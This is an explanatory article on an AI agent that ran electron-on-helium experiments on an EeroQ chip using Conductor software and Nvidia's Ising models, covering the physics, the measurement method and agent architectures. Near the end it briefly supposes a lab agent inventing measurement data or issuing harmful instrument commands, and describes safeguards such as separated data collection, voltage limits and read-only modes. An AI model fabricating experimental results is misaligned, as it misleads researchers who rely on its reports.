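# The EeroQ and Conductor autonomous quantum lab prototype built with Nvidia Ising

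## The announcement of April 14, 2026 and the background to it

The EeroQ and Conductor autonomous lab prototype is an AI-run physics experiment that the two companies announced on April 14, 2026. An AI agent received one instruction in plain English and operated a real chip from EeroQ, a quantum computing company in Chicago. An agent is a language model that uses tools to act, receives the results and chooses its next action. This one changed voltages on the chip to move electrons from one region to another, measured the faint electrical signal this produced, and repeated the experiment with different settings. It used the signal to judge whether the chip had trapped electrons, and plotted the data as they came in.

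In their joint press release, EeroQ (2026) and Conductor call the setup a "functional proof of concept for an autonomous quantum computing lab". They describe the experiment as a Sommer-Tanner protocol, which detects electrons held above liquid helium by shaking them with an alternating voltage on one electrode and sensing the current they induce in another. In a blog post, *The autonomous quantum lab*, Conductor adds that the electrodes lay beneath the helium, that the agent ran several sweeps (a sweep repeats a measurement while one setting changes in steps), and that there was "No researcher at the controls."

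### The three companies and their parts

EeroQ, founded in 2017, supplied the chip and the experiment. Its chief technology officer, Stephen Lyon, is a professor at Princeton, and its chief science officer, Johannes Pollanen, holds a chair at Michigan State University, according to a Northwestern University talk notice. Conductor Quantum, a San Francisco company usually called Conductor, supplied AI models of its own and the software that connected the AI to the instruments. It says it aims to build "quantum superintelligence", meaning AI that makes discoveries on quantum hardware faster than people can. Nvidia, the maker of AI chips, released a family of open models called Ising on the day of the announcement. Anyone may download them, run them on their own machines and retrain them. They are named after the Ising model, a mathematical model of magnetism, but are otherwise unrelated to it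 (Nvidia, 2026).

The press release includes a statement from an executive at each company. Nick Farina, EeroQ's chief executive, called the demonstration "just the beginning" and predicted that AI would greatly shorten the development of quantum computers. Brandon Severin, who runs Conductor, expects AI to make the field's greatest breakthroughs by "working independently", faster and on a larger scale than anyone has yet seen. Sam Stanwyck, Nvidia's director of quantum product, said the work shows "how transformative AI can be to develop and run quantum hardware". These forecasts and endorsements come from people with products to sell, and they go well beyond the reported result, in which the agent ran one kind of experiment several times on one test chip.

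### Which Ising model the agent used

The two companies write only "NVIDIA Ising", a name that covers two different products. Ising Calibration is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Ising Decoding is a pair of smaller neural networks for quantum error correction. In error correction, a quantum computer repeatedly runs check measurements on its qubits, and an ordinary computer works out from the results which errors have occurred. This second step, which Nvidia calls decoding, must be fast enough for the errors to be corrected before more accumulate.

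The agent almost certainly used Ising Calibration, although this is an inference. Nvidia's announcement lists EeroQ and Conductor among the twelve organizations already using Ising Calibration, and neither is among the twelve adopters of Ising Decoding. A decoder also needs a stream of check results from many qubits running an error-correcting code, and the experiment involved no such code. Stanwyck's statement mentions processor calibration but not decoding. Nvidia says in a technical post that Ising Calibration's training data was based on information from partners working with several kinds of hardware, including electrons on helium.

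*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, also supports this inference. It introduces Ising Calibration and a test of how well AI models interpret plots from quantum experiments. Two of its authors work at EeroQ and three at Conductor, including Severin, and 15 of the 243 test samples come from an electron-on-helium measurement. This evidence does not show how much of the work the Nvidia model did, since Conductor's own models also took part. Nvidia has since released version 1.5 of Ising Calibration. EeroQ and Conductor appear to have announced no further joint experiment up to early December 2026.

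A vision-language model receives a picture of a plot and a question, and returns a text answer, such as that the experiment succeeded or that the voltage range needs widening. Northwestern University, which contributed data to the project, describes the model's task as deciding from the complete figure whether an experiment worked or its settings need to change. The model cannot operate a laboratory by itself, so an agent has to turn its answer into the next command. Cao and colleagues call such models the "eyes" of calibration agents. They use pictures because almost every quantum experiment, whatever the hardware, ends in a plot that a person can look at, so a single model could in principle read them all without a separate interface for each machine.

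### Qubits and why they need calibration

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, a physical system that can be in a combination of two states, such as two energy levels of an atom or the two directions in which an electron's magnetism can point. A quantum computer manipulates combinations that extend over many qubits at once, which for certain problems should take far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer.

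Heat, stray electric fields and defects in nearby materials can disturb a qubit's quantum state, and physicists call the resulting loss of that state decoherence. According to Nvidia, the best quantum processors make about one error in a thousand operations, while useful applications need roughly one in a trillion. Error correction has to close most of that gap, but it works only if the underlying qubits already have low error rates.

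Calibration means measuring how a quantum device behaves and adjusting its control settings until it works as intended. It has to be repeated. Cao and colleagues explain that the right settings differ between platforms and drift over time because the surroundings fluctuate and the hardware is unstable. Each qubit needs dozens of experiments, and the result of one can invalidate another. For instance, if a qubit's natural frequency shifts, a control pulse tuned to the old frequency no longer has its intended effect, and the strength of that pulse has to be measured again.

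Conductor writes that a researcher can calibrate one small device in an afternoon, but that ten devices take multiple weeks and manual recalibration becomes impossible at 1,000 qubits. These are a vendor's round numbers, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. Even if each qubit took one afternoon and none affected its neighbors, calibrating 1,000 qubits would take one person about four working years, and the first settings would have drifted long before the last were ready. Nvidia similarly argues that present methods, which rely on people or simple algorithms, are too slow and do not scale. It says that agents using Ising Calibration can cut the time from days to hours.

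The April experiment dealt with an earlier stage than most of this. An electron has to be in the right place before anyone can tune it as a qubit, and the agent's task was to establish that electrons were present on the chip and moved in response to the voltages.

### Electrons on helium

Most quantum computers use superconducting circuits, or atoms held in place by electric fields or laser light. EeroQ takes a rarer approach, using electrons that float in vacuum just above liquid helium. Each electron slightly polarizes the liquid, and the resulting attraction pulls it toward the surface. An energy barrier of about one electronvolt keeps it from entering the liquid, as Koolstra, Glen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strong coupling of a microwave photon to an electron on helium*. Electrodes beneath the helium can steer the electron sideways.

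The idea is attractive because there is little near the electron to disturb it. Solid chips contain defects that trap stray charges, and many contain atomic nuclei whose magnetism disturbs a qubit. Liquid helium has neither problem. In RIKEN's *Reading qubits in an ultraclean environment* (2026), the physicist Asher Jennings points out that the only things close to the electron are helium atoms, "which are highly inert". Koolstra and colleagues cite a theoretical prediction that the electron's spin, the quantum property behind its magnetism, could hold a quantum state for more than ten seconds, which would be extraordinarily long for a qubit. EeroQ also stresses that ordinary chip factories can make its devices.

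The same isolation makes the spin hard to read. Its magnetism is too weak to detect directly, so researchers look for another property of the electron that they can measure and link to the spin. At RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, Jennings, Erika Kawakami and colleagues used microwaves to lift electrons into a higher energy state and detected the resulting small change in electrical capacitance. They did this with 10 million electrons at once and expect the method to work for one, but they have not yet shown this. EeroQ chose a different property, the electron's side-to-side motion in its trap.

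### How close EeroQ is to a working qubit

Researchers at Bell Labs and Michigan State University proposed qubits made from electrons on helium in 1999, and Lyon proposed a spin-based version in 2006. EeroQ's recent results concern separate parts of a quantum computer built this way. In 2025 the company reported trapping and controlling single electrons at temperatures above 1 kelvin, which is warm for the field and would make cooling easier. On January 15, 2026, EeroQ announced a control chip that carries electrons over long distances without losing them, and the peer-reviewed account followed in July. According to the trade publication Quantum Computing Report, the chip uses 14 control lines to steer packets of electrons through 128 channels, and the packets completed a billion transfers with no detectable loss. EeroQ's figure of a million electrons on fewer than 50 wires is an extrapolation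 from this design.

Koolstra and colleagues, all at EeroQ, reported the result that bears most directly on qubits. They held a single electron in a trap 1.4 micrometers across, next to a superconducting resonator, a circuit in which microwaves oscillate at a set frequency. When the electron's motion matches that frequency, the electron and a single microwave photon can pass energy back and forth. Physicists call the coupling strong when this exchange is faster than both the loss of energy from the resonator and the electron's decoherence, the loss of its quantum state. The team measured an exchange rate of 118 megahertz, against 23 megahertz for the resonator's losses and, at best, 61 megahertz for the electron's decoherence. The resonator's single peak also split into two when the frequencies matched, the standard sign that the electron and photon are acting as one system. Earlier attempts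 had failed because the interaction was too weak. The smaller trap and a redesigned resonator made the coupling energy about twenty times larger.

Strong coupling gives EeroQ a way to read the electron's motion and, eventually, to use that motion to read its spin, but the company does not yet have a qubit that can compute. At a decoherence rate of 61 megahertz, a superposition of the electron's two motional states lasts about 2.6 nanoseconds. The electron holds its energy much longer, up to 0.76 microseconds, so something must be disrupting the superposition without draining the energy. The team suspects either tiny waves on the helium surface or stray charges left over from loading the electrons, but could not tell which.

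Accounts of this result differ in how much they claim for it. In its announcement of June 16, 2026, EeroQ presented it as the first coupling to an actual qubit state in this system, adding that the motional qubit is only a means of reading the spin. Quantum Computing Report called it the first physical demonstration of an electron-on-helium qubit, but the same article says the company's next step is gate operations, the controlled changes of state from which a computation is built. *Researchers Clear Critical Hurdle For Electron-on-Helium Quantum Computing* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) quotes a passage in which the researchers place "coherent control of electron on helium charge qubits" in the future. The evidence better supports the more cautious reading. By June 2026, EeroQ had a candidate qubit and a promising way to read it, but had not yet demonstrated a gate. *Why this 98-qubit quantum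 computer is a big deal* (Vicinanza, 2026) reports that Quantinuum's Helios, a rival machine that uses trapped atoms, was by then running with 98 qubits.

The preprint reporting EeroQ's strong coupling is dated September 19, 2025, seven months before the agent demonstration, so the autonomous lab did not help to produce that result. EeroQ announced the result two months after the demonstration, when the peer-reviewed paper had just appeared in the journal *Nature Physics*. The agent's experiment was also much simpler. It detected electric charge and moved it about, which requires no control over the electron's quantum state, and it performed no qubit operations.

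## How electrons are trapped on helium and detected

In its April release, EeroQ identifies the hardware only as "an EeroQ test chip". *Selective Shuttling of Electrons on Helium Using a CMOS Control Platform*, a November 2025 preprint by Castoria, Byeon and colleagues, is the best guide to how such a chip works. It describes how EeroQ loads, moves and detects electrons on Wonder Lake, the 128-channel control chip it announced in January 2026, and gives the voltages for most of the steps. The agent's chip and settings may have been different, so the Wonder Lake numbers illustrate the method but may not match the April run.

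### Cooling, filling and charging the chip

The Wonder Lake chip measures 2.8 by 3.5 millimeters. The foundry SkyWater made it with a standard 130-nanometer process, which lays five layers of metal wiring over a silicon wafer. These layers normally connect transistors, but EeroQ uses the upper ones to form microchannels, which are trenches 2.5 micrometers wide and 1.8 micrometers deep with electrodes along the bottom. A single etching step opens the trenches after the chip comes back from the foundry.

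The team seals the chip in a copper enclosure and cools it to about 1.2 kelvin. Below about 2.17 kelvin, liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. Helium holds the electrons only weakly, so the cold also keeps them in place. *Quantum Electronics on Quantum Liquids and Solids* (Guo, Konstantinov and Jin, 2024), a review of the field, gives a binding energy of 0.68 thousandths of an electronvolt, which corresponds to a temperature of about 8 kelvin.

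Helium gas then enters through a thin steel tube and condenses. A film about 30 nanometers thick coats every surface, and capillary action, the effect that draws water up a narrow straw, fills the microchannels. The depth of the liquid sets the distance between the floating electrons and the electrodes beneath them. In *Image-charge detection of electrons on helium in an on-chip trapping device*, Belianchikov, Morais and Konstantinov (2025) checked how a similar device filled by connecting one of its electrodes to a resonant circuit. Liquid in the channels raises the circuit's capacitance, which lowers its frequency. As they let in more helium, the frequency dropped abruptly when the channels began to fill, and again when liquid covered the whole device.

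A small tungsten filament above the chip emits electrons into the enclosure when hot, and some land on the helium. About +5 volts on the electrodes beneath the channels attracts them, while −6 volts on the metal between the channels keeps them from spreading over the top of the chip. They gather in what EeroQ calls the Reservoir, a grid of crossing microchannels on the left side of the chip.

### The Sommer-Tanner measurement

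After firing the filament, the team has to find out whether any electrons landed. They can't attach two wires and pass a current, as they could with an ordinary conductor, because the electrons float in vacuum about 11 nanometers above the liquid helium, which does not conduct. W. Sommer and D. J. Tanner found a way around this in 1971 to measure how easily such electrons move. Their setup, which Guo and colleagues call "ingeniously simple", needs only electrodes under the helium, one to shake the electrons and another to sense them.

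The method relies on induced charge. An electron floating above a metal electrode pushes some of the metal's own electrons away down the wire, and they flow back when the floating electron moves off. The alternating voltage on the neighboring electrode moves the floating electrons back and forth, attracting them in the positive half of each cycle and repelling them toward the sensing electrode in the negative half. This motion produces a tiny alternating current in the sensing electrode's wire, although no charge crosses the helium.

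The current is very small, but the experimenter knows its frequency exactly. A lock-in amplifier picks out the part of the signal that has the same frequency as the drive and measures its size and phase (its timing relative to the drive). Sommer and Tanner calculated the electrons' mobility from changes in the phase. The size of the signal is usually enough to show that electrons are present and moving.

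On Wonder Lake, the electrode beneath the Reservoir has three parts. The team applies an alternating voltage of 1 volt to one outer part and measures the current in the other. A current confirms that electrons have landed, and the team repeats the check occasionally to make sure they are still there. Making the middle part more negative eventually stops the current, and the voltage that stops it gives the energy of the electrons in the Reservoir. From that energy and the area of the channels, Castoria and colleagues calculated that the Reservoir holds about three million electrons.

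### Loading a packet and moving it

The rest of the experiment uses far smaller groups, which the team calls packets. Thirty-four horizontal channels cross the Reservoir, each with a row of electrodes along its floor. Every third electrode shares a wire, so three wires control the whole row. When the team changes the three voltages in rotation, the points of lowest energy for the electrons move along the channel and carry the electrons with them. The charge-coupled devices in some digital cameras move charge in the same way.

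To load packets of electrons, the team puts +2 volts on the "Door" electrodes that separate the Reservoir from the row. Electrons flow into the row and settle above every third electrode. The team then returns the Doors to −5 volts, which cuts the electrons off from the Reservoir, and shifts the packets along the row by one period, which carries the leftmost packet into a sensor at the end of the channel.

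The sensor has five electrodes in a line. Drive and Sense lie on either side of a thin central electrode, the Barrier. A Confinement electrode at each end, set to −9 volts, keeps the packet of electrons from escaping. In the preprint's main example, the team drove the Drive electrode with an alternating voltage of 2 volts peak to peak at 8.72 megahertz. This made electrons cross the Barrier to Sense and return in each cycle.

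EeroQ can also choose which packet to move. Each of the 128 vertical channels on the right side of the chip has seven electrodes for this purpose. Two of the 14 control wires run beneath each of the seven positions, and each electrode connects to one of the two. This allows 2⁷, or 128, connection patterns, and each channel has a different one. To release a packet, the team applies the rotating voltages to the seven wires connected to its channel's electrodes. In every other channel, at least one electrode stays at −5 volts and blocks the packet.

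The team fetched a packet from each of the 128 channels in turn, and the sensors gave nearly the same signal every time. The team could have been detecting the same electrons repeatedly, so they then filled 96 sensors one after another without putting any packets back. The total signal grew as they filled more sensors.

### Removing the crosstalk

Drive and Sense are metal electrodes a few micrometers apart, so some of the drive voltage reaches Sense directly, without involving the floating electrons. This crosstalk can easily be much larger than the signal. If the capacitance between the two electrodes were only one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), a 2-volt swing would move as much charge as 12,500 electrons, while a floating electron can induce at most the charge of one.

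For this reason, Castoria and colleagues cancel the crosstalk before they load the sensor. They apply a smaller voltage to another of the sensor's electrodes, at the same frequency but nearly opposite in phase, and adjust it until the empty sensor's output is as small as possible. Any signal that appears after loading should then come from electrons.

This holds only while the cancellation stays accurate. Feldman, Fuchs and colleagues used a similar sensor at Princeton and warn in *Sensing Few Electrons Floating on Helium with High-Electron-Mobility Transistors* (2024) that a timing slip between the two voltages can create a false signal. They took both voltages from one generator and steadied it with a rubidium clock. Some crosstalk remained, so they measured each packet once with the electrons free to move and once with a strongly negative electrode blocking them, then subtracted the blocked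 reading from the free one.

### The pinch-off curve

Blocking the electrons gradually gives more information than blocking them all at once. At a mild Barrier voltage, they cross freely and the signal is large. As the voltage becomes more negative, fewer electrons cross and the signal falls, disappearing at the pinch-off threshold, the voltage at which none can cross. Crosstalk between the metal electrodes should not produce this gradual decline, because crosstalk does not depend on whether electrons can get past the Barrier.

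The threshold depends on how many electrons are present. Electrons repel one another, so those in a crowded channel have more energy and need a higher barrier to stop them. *Transport Measurements of Surface Electrons in 200 nm Deep Helium-Filled Microchannels* (Asfaw, Kleinbaum and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in a device with two reservoirs joined by one narrow channel. At densities of 1.58, 1.97 and 2.56 billion electrons per square centimeter, the current stopped at −340, −480 and −720 millivolts, respectively.

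Rees, Kuroda and colleagues (2011), in *Transport Measurements of Strongly-Correlated Electrons on Helium in a Classical Point-Contact Device*, derived the relation for a device of the same general design. If the electrons form a smooth sheet of charge, and with the symbols simplified, the threshold is

B = [(1 − a)R − cU − (e n d / ε)] / b

Here B is the barrier voltage at which the current stops, R the voltage on the reservoir electrodes and U the voltage on the metal around the channels. The letter e stands for the charge of an electron, n for the number of electrons per unit area, d for the depth of the helium and ε for its permittivity, which describes how it responds to an electric field. The fractions a, b and c add up to one and measure how strongly the reservoir, barrier and surrounding electrodes each affect the potential at the barrier. With R and U fixed, a larger n makes B more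 negative.

Real devices depart from this formula. Rees and colleagues found that the current falls in small steps near the threshold, because only a whole number of electrons can pass through the gap side by side. They also had to allow for unexplained voltage offsets on the electrodes, and Asfaw and colleagues found an offset of about 70 millivolts in their device. The same threshold on two chips can therefore correspond to different numbers of electrons. A person or an agent has to compare the threshold with earlier measurements on the same chip, or with a simulation, rather than apply one fixed cutoff to every chip.

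The loss of the signal also doesn't prove that the channel is empty. Belianchikov and colleagues measured the current through their device while using millimeter waves to excite the electrons in its central trap. They still detected electrons there after the current had stopped. According to their simulation, the middle of the trap empties before its ends, and some electrons can also remain in shallow dips in the potential near the gaps between electrodes.

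On Wonder Lake the team varied the Barrier and Confinement voltages together, which extended the curve into a two-dimensional map with a boundary between moving and stationary electrons. They then simulated the packet with a chosen number of electrons, finding the electrons' lowest-energy positions at the two extremes of the drive voltage and the total charge they induced on Sense at each extreme. The difference between the two charges gives the expected signal. Castoria and colleagues repeated this for different numbers of electrons, and a simulation with 37 reproduced one measured map very well, including the position of its boundary.

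### How large the signal is

The preprint gives this formula for the voltage that the instruments should record:

V = (1 / 2√2) × (G N / 2πC) × Δq

V is the root-mean-square voltage, a kind of average over the cycle, and Δq is the change in the charge induced on one Sense electrode between the two extremes of the drive. G is the amplifier's gain, 6. N is the number of sensors the team measured together, 34, and C is the capacitance between the Sense wiring and ground, 19 picofarads. Dividing by 2√2 converts a peak-to-peak swing into a root-mean-square value.

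In the test of the 128 channels, the average signal was 26 microvolts, which the team converted to 45 electrons per packet. Each packet had 34 copies in identical parts of the chip, and the amplifier received the sum of their signals. Dividing 26 microvolts by 45 gives about 0.58 microvolts for one electron in every copy, and dividing that by 34 gives about 17 nanovolts for one electron in one copy. The amplifier's noise is roughly 10 nanovolts in a one-second measurement, so a lone electron in a single sensor would be hard to detect. Adding the copies' signals makes the total 34 times larger without multiplying the amplifier's noise.

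The 2π in the formula is probably a misprint. A charge Δq on a capacitance C produces a voltage Δq/C at any frequency. Faster motion produces a larger current, but a capacitor impedes a higher-frequency current less, and the two effects cancel. Feldman and colleagues give the equivalent formula without the 2π.

The measured voltages also suggest that the 2π is a mistake. If an electron induced its full charge on Sense and then none, the formula without the 2π would predict 18 nanovolts per copy, close to the 17 worked out from the experiment. With the 2π, it predicts less than 3. The comparison is only approximate, because a real electron induces about half its charge on an electrode of this kind, according to a simulation by Feldman and colleagues, and the 26 microvolts came from a second amplifier for which the preprint gives neither gain nor capacitance. For the printed formula to be correct,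 that amplifier's ratio of gain to capacitance would have to be at least six times the first one's. The mistake probably did not affect the electron counts, because Castoria and colleagues matched their simulations to both the position of the pinch-off boundary and the size of the signal, and a sixfold error would have made the two disagree.

### Whether the packets held single electrons

To see how small a packet they could make, the team repeatedly took packets out of the sensors, let some electrons spill back into the Reservoir and measured what was left. The boundaries on the resulting maps best fitted simulations with 11, 7, 2 and finally 1 electron per sensor. When the team tried to remove more, the boundary stopped moving and the signal became too small to measure, as expected if the smallest packets held one electron.

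The evidence is indirect, however, because every reading combined 34 sensors and the "1" is an average. If electrons landed in the sensors at random, an average of one per sensor would leave more than a third of the sensors empty and put two or more electrons in about a quarter of them. Repulsion between the electrons should make the filling more even, but the fits do not show by how much. In a single sensor, the signal should drop in distinct steps as electrons leave one at a time. Castoria and colleagues saw no clear steps, which they attribute to measuring the sensors together. They expect that thinner helium and less stray capacitance could make the signal 10 to 100 times larger, enough to detect one electron in one sensor.

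Other groups' results include stronger evidence and an example of how an average can mislead. Guo and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which a superconducting transistor, a much more sensitive charge detector, registered five separate steps as five electrons left a trap. They also describe an attempt by Maika Takita and EeroQ's Stephen Lyon to reduce the number of electrons per packet in 78 parallel channels. The signal stopped falling, as it should when each channel is down to its last electron, but the calibration gave about two electrons per channel.

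The April release says that in this protocol engineers "worked to move single electrons between two different regions". EeroQ's earlier work makes this plausible but does not establish it for the agent's run. The Quantum Insider's *EeroQ Demonstrates Single-Electron Quantum Control Above 1 Kelvin* explains that the company's 2025 result used a different method, a microwave resonator whose frequency shifts when an electron enters the trap. *Long-range shuttling of a single electron bound to superfluid helium*, a conference talk by Fuchs, describes a closer precedent from Princeton, where a better amplifier, better wiring and a tenfold higher drive frequency made single electrons detectable without a resonator. The Princeton group moved a total of one electron through six parallel channels. For Wonder Lake, the published evidence supports an average of about one electron per sensor. The agent's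 task did not depend on the exact number, because ten electrons also produce a signal that disappears at pinch-off, and their signal is stronger.

### Telling one fault from another

A clear pinch-off curve is good evidence that the whole chain works, from the filament to the amplifier. A flat line is much harder to interpret because it can mean that there are no electrons, that they cannot move, or that the amplifier is not passing on their signal, and the plot alone may not show which. A model given only the plot would have to guess, but an agent can run another measurement, though the April agent may not have needed to.

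Crosstalk, usually a nuisance, can help test the detection circuit. Switching off the cancelling voltage sends a strong signal to the Sense electrode even when the chip holds no electrons, and a working amplifier will detect it. If no signal appears, either the amplifier or the wire to the Drive electrode has failed. To find out which, the experimenter can feed a known signal straight into the amplifier, as Feldman and colleagues did to measure their amplifier's response.

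Uncancelled crosstalk can also distort an otherwise good curve. The lock-in amplifier measures the sum of the crosstalk and the electrons' signal. If the two have opposite phases, the electrons' signal reduces the total, and the curve rises at pinch-off instead of falling.

The table applies this reasoning to a plot of signal size against Barrier voltage.

| Fault | Appearance of the plot | Measurement that identifies it |
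|---|---|---|
| No electrons in the sensor | Flat, close to zero | Repeat the Reservoir check. A current there means that the packet failed to load. No current means that the filament or the helium needs attention. |
| Barrier closed throughout the sweep | Flat, close to zero, although electrons are present | Extend the sweep to more positive voltages. The signal appears once electrons can cross. |
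| Crosstalk not cancelled | Large signal even where the Barrier should block all electrons; any step sits on this background and may go the wrong way | Empty the sensor and measure again. Crosstalk remains, and readjusting the cancelling voltage removes it. |
| Amplifier dead | Flat, often with less noise than usual | Switch off the cancelling voltage, then feed a known signal into the amplifier. A dead amplifier responds to neither. |
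| Channels not filled with helium | Flat, and the Reservoir check finds no current even after the filament has fired again | Look for the drop in resonant frequency that Belianchikov and colleagues used to follow the filling. |
| Stray electrons on the top metal | A signal from a sensor that should be empty, or a threshold that moves between repeats | Make the top metal briefly more negative, empty the sensor and measure again. Feldman and colleagues repeated this until no more electrons appeared. |

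## How an English instruction becomes commands to laboratory instruments

A language model produces only text, so other software has to turn some of that text into instrument commands and return the measurements in a form the model can use. Most agents do this with tools. A tool is a function, such as one that sweeps a voltage, that a programmer describes to the model by its name, purpose and required settings. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, the agent software runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes another request or stops.

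In Conductor's general description, a person defines the objective, and the agent connects to the hardware, runs the experiment, interprets the results and decides what to do next. The table breaks this loop into smaller steps, using an invented search for a pinch-off threshold as the example. The last column distinguishes what EeroQ and Conductor report about the April run from what is inferred from better-documented systems.

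| Step | Invented example | The April run |
|---|---|---|
| A person states a goal | "Check whether the sensor holds electrons." | Reported: one prompt in plain English. |
| The agent picks a measurement and its settings | Sweep the Barrier from 0 to −2 volts in 100 points. | Partly reported. The setup repeated the experiment with different settings. How the agent picked them is an inference. |
| Software sets the voltages and collects data | Set each voltage, wait, read the lock-in amplifier. | Reported. The individual commands are an inference. |
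| Software draws a plot | Signal size against Barrier voltage. | Reported: plots in real time. |
| A vision-language model assesses the plot | "The signal disappears at −1.3 volts. The sweep succeeded." | Partly reported. The agent judged whether trapping had worked. That Ising Calibration read the plots for it is an inference. |
| The agent records the result | Save the data, the threshold and the verdict. | Reported: logged results. |
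| The agent chooses the next run | Repeat with a different Confinement voltage. | Inference. The companies report repeated runs, which could also have followed a list fixed in advance. |

### Conductor's toolkit

According to the April release, "Conductor's quantum AI toolkit" connected Ising to the experiment. Two Conductor products fit that description. One is Control, commercial calibration software whose product page, *Put your QPU online*, lists EeroQ among its users. According to Conductor Quantum's *Overview* of the product, Control repeatedly measures, analyses and decides what to do next. It may adjust a setting and measure again, compensate for crosstalk, or move to the next calibration step.

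The other is Stanza, an open-source Python framework. According to Conductor Quantum's *Stanza Overview*, the company built it while automating the tune-up of 128 double quantum dots, which are pairs of tiny electron traps in a semiconductor. EeroQ and Conductor may not have used Stanza in April, but its public code shows most clearly how a chosen measurement becomes a series of voltages.

A Stanza user writes a configuration file that lists each electrode on the chip, the instrument channel that controls it, and its allowed voltage range. The user then writes measurement routines as short Python functions. One of Conductor's examples sweeps a barrier electrode from −2 volts to 0 in 100 points and measures the current at each point. Stanza's runner takes the settings from the file, executes the routine and logs the data. It also accepts changes when it runs a routine, so one line of code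 can repeat the sweep on another electrode with 50 points. An agent connected to the runner would need to supply only the routine's name and the values to change.

Conductor wrote that example for a semiconductor chip, where current flows out through a metal contact. A Sommer-Tanner version would need an alternating drive voltage and a lock-in amplifier or an equivalent. Stanza includes drivers for a multichannel voltage source and for a control unit that can measure radio-frequency signals, and users can add drivers for other instruments. The routine's measurement step would have to change for EeroQ's chip, but the voltage sweep around it could stay much the same.

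Conductor offers two ways to analyse the data. Its own models take the measured numbers and return values such as the position of a line in a plot. Conductor Quantum's *Quickstart* lists separate models for pinch-off curves, turn-on curves and electron unloading, among others. Ising Calibration instead takes a picture of the plot and returns a written assessment. In Conductor's online service, this assessment also covers which values to extract, according to Conductor Quantum's *NVIDIA Ising Calibration*. The first request to the service can take several minutes while the model starts up, but later ones are usually fast.

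Conductor opened this service to its customers on April 15, the day after the announcement, under the heading *NVIDIA Ising Calibration agent and QEC Decoding models*. It has since labelled the service deprecated, which usually means a feature is being phased out. Both kinds of analysis may have contributed to the April experiment. A model trained on pinch-off data can return a threshold in volts, while a model that reads images might detect that the plot isn't a pinch-off curve.

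The part of the system that takes English instructions may have come from Coda, Conductor's product for using quantum computers through ordinary language. *Coda natural language quantum computing*, Conductor's launch notice on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, lists connecting Coda to Conductor's tune-up software as a next step. Nvidia also lists Coda among the coding agents its partners have used to run the Ising workflow. However, the tools Conductor has published for Coda, described in Conductor Quantum's *MCP integration*, simulate, translate and analyse quantum programs. They do not operate laboratory instruments, so the April agent would have needed other tools.

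### Nvidia's agent blueprint

Nvidia publishes its own example agent, the Quantum Calibration Agent Blueprint, for laboratories to copy and adapt. It is a script built on the NeMo Agent Toolkit, Nvidia's software for connecting language models to tools. According to Nvidia, the user enters an experiment workflow and the agent manages the vision-language model that evaluates the results, so a person still supplies the plan. With version 1.5 of Ising Calibration in July 2026, Nvidia extended the blueprint to other models, including large ones that companies offer over the internet, so a laboratory can replace the model that reads the plots without rebuilding the rest.

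In *Case Study*, a September 2026 report from MIT and OpenAI, Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues divide a measurement on superconducting qubits into five steps. The user defines the measurement, the group's existing software sends the pulses and collects the signal, the software plots and fits the data, the user inspects the plots, and the software saves the new settings. An agent took over the user's two steps, and the existing software still did the rest.

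The agent had a written guide, which the team calls a skill, for each type of measurement. Each skill contains template code, the calibrations that must come first, tips for choosing settings, common physical causes of failure, and sample plots of good and bad results. The researchers spent several months working out what the agent needed. An instruction can be one sentence long because the agent can use these guides to interpret it for that laboratory.

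### How a model learns a laboratory's procedures

Research instruments and procedures keep changing, so with a fixed set of tools, someone has to write a new tool for each new task. *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the University of Chicago that instead lets the model write new Python code at every step. The system, called the Heuristic Autonomous Lab (HAL), runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

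HAL uses the language model in two roles. The planner reads the session history and the relevant laboratory documents, then writes an instruction for the next step in English. The developer turns that instruction into Python code, which a separate program executes. The code saves its measurements to a file and returns a short message, such as "Found 4 resonators". The planner specifies in advance what this message should report. This lets the model respond to a result without reading long columns of decimal numbers, which Li and colleagues say often confuse language models.

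The laboratory's procedures come from a collection of text documents, including instrument manuals, standard protocols and code examples. Gemini had no prior information about the group's control software, so it depended on these documents. A search component finds the relevant documents, discards the rest and then searches for anything the relevant ones refer to, for about five rounds at most. After a successful task, a researcher can check the code and add it to the collection. The team left out the documentation for its ready-made measurement routines, so HAL had to build its experiments from individual pulses.

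In the first of two demonstrations, a researcher asked HAL to find eight resonators but deliberately gave it a frequency range that covered only four. HAL scanned the range and reported four. After the researcher told it to widen the range, HAL found all eight, scanned each one closely and calculated how quickly each loses energy. The process took about five minutes. The demonstration doesn't show whether HAL would have noticed by itself that four were missing, because the researcher stepped in.

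The second experiment, which was new to HAL, measures how often reading out a qubit pushes it out of its two working states, an error called leakage. A chatbot extracted the method from a published paper. HAL combined this with the laboratory's own guides to write a plan, which the team added to the document collection. HAL then wrote and ran the code.

The method reads the qubit repeatedly and, between readings, applies a pulse at random that should flip its state. As long as the qubit stays in its working states, the readings change when there was a pulse and stay the same when there was none. Once it has leaked, the pulses no longer work and this correlation disappears. After j readings, the average correlation is

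C = ½ [A + B(1 − L)ʲ]

where L is the probability of leakage per reading, and A and B account for other errors. HAL fitted L = 0.124 ± 0.017, which means that the part of the correlation that decays falls to about half after five readings. The run took about three minutes, including the measurement.

Both times apply only when the prompts are already prepared, and two successful examples are too few to give a success rate. Li and colleagues did not check the leakage figure against an independent measurement, although the data followed the expected decay. To guard against invented data, they had HAL collect and analyse measurements in separate steps. The code that collects the data is written without knowledge of the later analysis, so made-up numbers are more likely to cause an obvious failure than a convincing result. The main weakness they acknowledge is that HAL depends on its documents.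 Someone has to collect them, and they keep HAL close to what people already know how to do.

### Protecting the hardware

A model that writes its own commands can write a harmful one, and the simplest protection is a limit on each setting. Stanza's sample configuration allows every electrode between −3 and +3 volts and restricts how fast the voltage may change. The limits have to suit the chip, since these would block the −9 volts that EeroQ's team puts on the Confinement electrodes of its Wonder Lake chip. Even suitable limits can't protect the experiment itself, because changing a Confinement electrode from −9 volts to 0 might stay within them and damage nothing, yet let the packet of electrons escape.

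A laboratory can also restrict which operations the model can perform. InstrMCP, software that connects language models to physics instruments, has a safe mode in which the model can read from the instruments but not control them. The user has to switch on execution separately.

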